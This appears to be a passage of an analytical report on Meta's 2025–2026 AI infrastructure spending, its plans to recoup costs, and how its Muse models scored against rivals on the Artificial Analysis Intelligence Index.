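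Zuckerberg accepts that Meta may be overbuilding. In Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), he said that an AI bubble would be expensive but "not necessarily the end of the world". On Meta's earnings call that October, he argued that if superintelligence arrives early, a company without enough compute will miss the opportunity. If it arrives late, he said, Meta can use the spare chips in its existing business, and at worst it can pause building until its needs catch up with its capacity.

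The argument can be reconstructed as a simple inequality, though Zuckerberg has not written it this way. Meta should build early if

p × L > (1 − p) × W

where p is the chance of an early breakthrough, L is the loss from missing it, and W is the money wasted if there is none. Suppose that missing the breakthrough would cost nine times as much as overbuilding. Building early then makes sense whenever p is above 10%. Someone who thinks an early breakthrough quite unlikely could still agree with Zuckerberg.

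But this assumes that a company with enough capacity will also have a good enough model to benefit. Let q be the chance that it will. Capacity without a good model wastes the money and misses the breakthrough as well, so the condition becomes

p × q × L > (1 − p × q) × W

In the same example, if q is one half, p has to be above 20%, twice the earlier threshold. Meta had reason to worry about q, since it had put 32,000 chips into Behemoth and never released the model. In *Muse Wonder*, Zuckerberg told the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026) about Meta deciding in late 2025 whether to spend $100 billion or $200 billion: "We haven't seen the models yet."

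Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, seems to have understood the problem. Wang said on the same podcast that, at a gathering of executives in Hawaii around the same time, she repeatedly took him aside to say that "this model has to work" and that failure would be very bad financially. The wording is his recollection, but the story is hard to reconcile with the more reassuring parts of Zuckerberg's argument. If Meta's existing business could absorb the spare chips at little cost, a bad model would have been disappointing but not a financial disaster, so Li apparently thought that W was large.

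W would probably also be largest when Meta needed it to be small. If AI demand fell short, other companies would have spare chips too, so Meta would earn little by renting out its own. Meta would also lose money by waiting for demand to recover, because chips lose value quickly as better ones appear.

Zuckerberg's case for building now is more convincing for buildings and power than for chips. A data center takes years to build (two to three for the one in Alberta), so a company that starts late can't catch up quickly. Judging by the Alberta and Hyperion figures, buildings and power cost only about $10 billion a gigawatt, much less than the chips. Meta could build the sites early and delay some of the chip spending until it had seen how its models were doing, though chips might be scarce by then.

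### How Meta says the money will come back

According to Witman, investors "flinched" each time Meta raised its spending forecast, and Otto wrote before the October results that they still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns for shareholders. When the results came out, Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading despite the negative cash flow. Investors evidently tolerate the spending more readily when revenue is growing quickly.

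That growth is Meta's best reply so far. Meta credits AI with choosing posts and ads that hold people's attention better. "Our investments are paying off," Zuckerberg said of the quarter in which revenue rose 26%. The chips clearly have a use in choosing posts and ads, which lowers W. But the systems that select ads are different from large language models like Muse, and they were improving before MSL existed. Higher ad revenue is therefore weak evidence that Meta needed to pay for a frontier model. Wallace points out that the new models could even hurt advertising. If people use Meta's Muse agent to shop, they may see fewer of the ads that pay for it.

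Meta also plans to sell computing power. Without a cloud business, it has had to pay for its data centers alone. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that Meta was building a cloud business to sell AI computing power and was also considering selling raw capacity. Zuckerberg confirmed the cloud plans a few weeks later. This would let Meta recover some of its costs if it has built too much, at least while other companies are short of chips. But Meta would be competing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and its own researchers couldn't use the chips it rents out.

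Subscriptions are another possible source of revenue. At $20 a month, a common price for AI services, about 62 million subscribers would cover the $15 billion a year that Zuckerberg says a gigawatt costs to run. That is less than 2% of the 3.5 billion people who use Meta's apps each day. To cover Hyperion at its full five gigawatts, Meta would need more than 300 million subscribers.

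## What the Muse models show about money and research leadership

Few people will pay $20 a month for an assistant that is clearly worse than its rivals, so Meta's chances of earning its money back depend partly on how good its models are. Meta released its first Muse model in April 2026 and at least one more every month from July to November. The best independent record of their quality is the Intelligence Index, the composite benchmark on which Llama 4 Maverick had trailed DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o.

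### How the Intelligence Index works

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5.0 of the index on October 27. It is a weighted average of nine tests, with a quarter of the weight each on knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Several of the tests give the model a computer and a job to finish. In FrontierCode 2.0, which counts for 15%, the model edits real open-source software, and an edit that fails any essential check scores zero. In AA-Briefcase, also 15%, the model works through the files of a long business project, and other AI models grade its reports and compare them with competitors' reports. The results produce an Elo rating, on a scale similar to LMArena's, which the firm converts into a fraction:

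score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

A rating of 1,800 becomes 0.65, which is worth 9.75 of the 15 available points. According to Artificial Analysis's published methodology, the tests are mostly text and in English, so the index is a poor guide to how well a model handles speech or other languages. One test, HLE-Diamond, comes partly from Scale AI, and Meta owns nearly half of that company. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top three places on that test, so the connection doesn't seem to have helped Meta.

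Artificial Analysis replaces the tests in its index as models master them, and harder tests lower every model's score. Maverick scored 49 in April 2025 and 18 a year later. The first Muse Spark fell from 52 to 43 between April and July 2026, after the firm moved the index toward agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Scores also depend on grading. On August 6, the firm switched to better graders and a corrected banking test, which added 2.7 points to Muse Spark 1.2, the largest increase for any model (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

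So scores are comparable only within the same version. The gaps between models aren't directly comparable across versions either, because harder tests can widen them. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5.0.

### Meta's score against the leader's

The table gives the scores at each launch. Most come from Artificial Analysis, but the leaders' April score of 57 comes from labindex, a site that catalogs AI models, and the October scores come from Chen (2026), *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*.

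| Release in 2026 | Who could use the variant that earned the score | Meta | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April | Anyone, through Meta's AI app; developers by invitation | 52 | 57 (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July | Anyone, as a public preview | 51 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2, August | Developers, through Meta's paid interface | 54 | 61 (Claude Opus 5) | 7 |
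| Muse Spark 1.3, September | Selected partners | 62 | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 4 |
| Muse Wonder Full, October | Subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's programming tool | 56 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 2 |

The summer scores allow the most direct comparison, because Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) also gives the earlier models' scores on the benchmark version then in use. On that version, Meta's best publicly available model went from 53 points in July to 57 in August and 61 in September. Anthropic's best went from 62 to 66 over the same period, about half Meta's gain, which left Meta five points behind.

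The September score of 62 came from a setting of Muse Spark 1.3 that reasons for longer before answering, which Meta had opened only to partners. The public setting scored one point lower, a far smaller gap than the one between the two Mavericks. Third place didn't last. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put OpenAI's new model at 61, level with the public version of Muse Spark 1.3. The day after that, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the mix of tests, which lifted GPT-6 Astra to second and left Meta third among the laboratories.

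Most of the gains came in agentic work, Meta's weakest area. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) found the first model strong in vision and reasoning but unremarkable at agentic tasks. Each of the next three releases was better at these tasks, and by September the partners' version of Muse Spark 1.3 had the highest score of any model on the banking test, in which models use tools to help bank customers.

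The models' factual knowledge hardly improved. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) report results on AA-Omniscience, a test that rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong guesses but not refusals. From the first Muse Spark to version 1.2, the rate of wrong guesses fell from 73% to 28%, and the share of questions answered correctly fell from 45% to 38%. The later models more often declined to answer when unsure, which is a real improvement for users but doesn't require more knowledge.

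### Meta's position after the November releases

Version 5.0 came out fifteen days after Muse Wonder, and Meta did much worse on it. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Muse Wonder Full must therefore have scored 50 or less. It had been two points behind Opus 5.5 and was now at least eight behind, although neither model had changed. The ordinary Muse Wonder, the version developers can buy, scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

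The leading models then improved again. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's model 65 points on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points over its predecessor, which puts it at about 62, ahead of a new Google model at 60. Muse Wonder was thus 21 points behind the leader, and Muse Wonder Full at least 15. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)* gives Meta's September model 36 points, slightly below the median of comparable models. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* lists Meta's small open model from August at 6.

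There is mixed evidence that Meta tuned its Muse models to the public tests, an obvious suspicion after Llama 4. Tests that are private or have hidden answers make up 60% of version 5.0, up from 20% in the summer. Muse Wonder Full's only first place was on a public test, GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents. But the ordinary Muse Wonder tied with GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench, whose tasks are private, and Muse Spark 1.3 had come fourth on the private AA-Briefcase. The new tests may instead be harder in ways that suit Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI also lost ground when the version changed.

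Price doesn't explain the gap either. Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per index task and the leader, Fable 5.2, costs $26.54, so Fable is using far more computation. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol outscored Muse Wonder, with 55, at $1.27 a task. LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026), written the day after the launch and before version 5.0, judged the models competitive on paper but criticized their pricing and Meta's lack of support for businesses.

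Meta does better with cheap models. Muse Ember, a small model it released in November, scores 36 at 14 cents a task, a third of what Claude Haiku 5.5 costs for the same score. The low price alone doesn't prove good research, because a rich company can sell below cost, and Zuckerberg had promised "aggressive pricing" in July (Weiss, 2026). But Ember also used roughly a third as many output tokens as Haiku, which is evidence of real efficiency.

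### Better methods or more computing power?

Meta has offered two explanations for its recovery. In April, after spending nine months rebuilding its model from scratch, it credited better methods. Meta says it can match Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the compute, and labindex repeats the tenfold figure. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta presented Muse Spark, which was still weak at coding, as a successful test of a new design that it would then scale up. If the tenfold figure is right, each of Meta's chips had become as useful as ten were a year earlier, at least for reaching Maverick's level.

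It is hard to know how much compute that means, because Maverick learned partly from the outputs of the much larger Behemoth. By the six-operations rule, training Maverick on 30 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, while Behemoth would need about 5 × 10²⁵. If Meta counted only Maverick's own training, a tenth is a very small run. If it also counted Behemoth's, a tenth is more than Maverick's own training took. The claim also covers only the compute needed to reach an older level of performance, not the total Meta used for Muse Spark.

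Maverick was also easy to improve on because it didn't work through problems in a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI had already introduced that method when Llama 4 came out. Muse Spark does reason before it answers, which probably accounts for a good part of the rise from Maverick's 18 points to Muse Spark's 52. Meta's methods clearly got better, but the evidence doesn't show that Meta invented them. Some of the improvement came from progress across the whole field, and some presumably came from the people Meta hired from OpenAI and Google.

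In October Meta gave more of the credit to scale. In its announcement of Muse Wonder, Meta says it trained the model at Prometheus and built it on a "larger, stronger" base model, the product of pretraining. As evidence that this mattered, Meta ran Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort and scored them on the kinds of task it had targeted in post-training and on kinds it had not. Both models did better on the untargeted tasks when they reasoned for longer. But when the two scored equally on targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full scored higher on untargeted ones. Meta concludes that the gains from post-training carry over better to other kinds of task when the base model is stronger.

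This is plausible and fits the earlier results on factual knowledge. Models learn most of their facts in pretraining, so if versions 1.1 and 1.2 were largely new post-training on a similar base model, they would have improved at tasks without gaining factual knowledge. A larger base model would then be the natural next step.

Still, the experiment compares only two models, and they may differ in their data and training methods as well as their size. Meta also decided which tasks counted as familiar, and ran the tests itself. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) similarly argues that we cannot tell from a difference in Intelligence Index scores which design choice caused it. The possible causes he lists include training data, post-training and reasoning settings. Training a model of the older size with the newer methods would separate the effect of size from the effect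 of the methods.

Version 5.0 is a rough outside check because several of its tests were new. The ordinary Muse Wonder beat Muse Spark 1.3 on it by eight points, as expected if Meta's explanation is right. But Muse Wonder Full's standing dropped, which suggests that Anthropic's models handle unfamiliar tests better than Meta's do.

Unless Meta hid a large increase in the compute used for Muse Spark, better methods probably made the company competitive again, and scale then improved its models further. The failure of Behemoth also suggests that methods mattered, since Meta had enough chips to train it.

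### The case that money worked

Wang and Zuckerberg both think the spending made sense, but for somewhat different reasons. Wang argued in interviews published in October 2026 that a few exceptional researchers produce most of the value. If he is right, money can buy research leadership. Zuckerberg wrote on August 10 that rivals absorb one another's innovations within months. Research leadership would then matter less, because a company with competent researchers and enough chips could stay near the front without making the discoveries itself.

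Meta's record up to mid-October supports them. Eighteen months after Llama 4, only one model scored higher than Muse Wonder Full on the tests then in use. Meta probably could not have recovered so fast without paying for new people. Even the skeptic M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, credited Meta with getting back near the frontier at remarkable speed. He wrote this in *Meta's Complicated AI Context* on August 28, 2026, before Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder came out.

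Llama 4's failure, which is often cited against this case, shows only that spending on chips did not make up for a team's poor methods. Hiring researchers apparently did improve the methods. Someone who believes that research leadership is the scarce ingredient can accept both points and still think Meta was right to buy it.

### Moonshot and the cost of catching up

Moonshot, a startup with far less capital, is a more awkward comparison for Meta. Its Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026, scored 57, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, released a week earlier, scored 51. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six laboratories with a model above 50 that month, up from two in early June. Besides Meta and Moonshot, the newcomers were Z AI, another Chinese company, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Because four laboratories got close to the leader within about six weeks, getting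 close is weak evidence that any one of them has exceptional researchers.

Meta had overtaken Moonshot by early September, when it ranked two places higher among laboratories. In October, Muse Wonder Full was a point ahead of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On version 5.0, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro has 46 points, two more than the Muse Wonder that developers can buy. Muse Wonder Full may be ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro or behind it. On this measure, Meta's spending has bought at most a small advantage over Moonshot.

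Meta's spending may still be useful, since much of it pays for capacity that Meta hasn't finished building, or that serves users and selects ads. Moonshot has not led the index, so its success shows only that a company can get near the frontier cheaply. The leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, also spend enormous sums. Leading may well take both money and research, in which case Meta's spending is necessary but not enough.

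Zuckerberg's point that innovations spread within months explains how Meta could recover so quickly, but it also means that Meta's own advances will reach competitors just as fast. A company that relies on absorbing other people's ideas should expect to be a few months behind, and competitors can improve a lot in that time. Meta was two points off the lead in mid-October, and before the end of November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released stronger models.

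### A chance that benchmarks can't win back

Some of Meta's critics care less about scores. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive, told Axios on June 25, 2026 that the company had "completely fumbled" its chance to lead in AI. Constantin (2026), in *Chamath Palihapitiya*, recalls that in 2022 he had thought Meta well placed because it knew so much about its users. Facebook could have offered a chatbot to billions of people when ChatGPT took off, but it didn't. Palihapitiya spoke two weeks before Muse Spark 1.1 came out, so he had seen only Meta's first new model. But a better model in 2026 doesn't answer his complaint, which is mostly about an opportunity missed in 2022 and 2023.

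Siegler argues that Meta has lately struggled to build products people want when it cannot buy them. His example is Manus, a startup that makes AI agents. Meta bought it, but China blocked the deal, and by August the two companies were being separated.

The Muse agent's chief advantage is distribution. Meta can promote it in its own apps, so it could win a very large audience even without the best model. When the agent launched in October, it did not yet run on Muse Wonder, which Meta planned to offer to paying subscribers first. Sign-ups are therefore evidence of Meta's reach, but not much evidence of the strength of its research.

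### Ideas that others follow

Meta has bought research leadership once before, in the sense of producing something others adopted, but it did so by hiring a scientist and waiting several years. Siegler recounts that Zuckerberg hired LeCun in 2013 after losing the bidding for the AI laboratory DeepMind. That hire led to PyTorch, the free software that much of the field, including Meta's competitors, now uses to build its models.

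Nothing in the Muse series has had that kind of influence yet. The Muse Wonder announcement names two features: Active Memory, which recalls relevant details from earlier conversations, and Active Focus, which keeps the model working toward a difficult goal. Both sound useful, but rivals have been working on memory and long tasks too.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published major mathematical proofs that their models had produced. Meta's announcement focuses on law, finance, health and programming. This may reflect what Meta wants to sell more than what its models can do, and it is unclear whether Meta has comparable results that it has publicized less. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, the public Muse Spark models improved quickly, from 11% in April to 26% in September, but still failed most of the problems.
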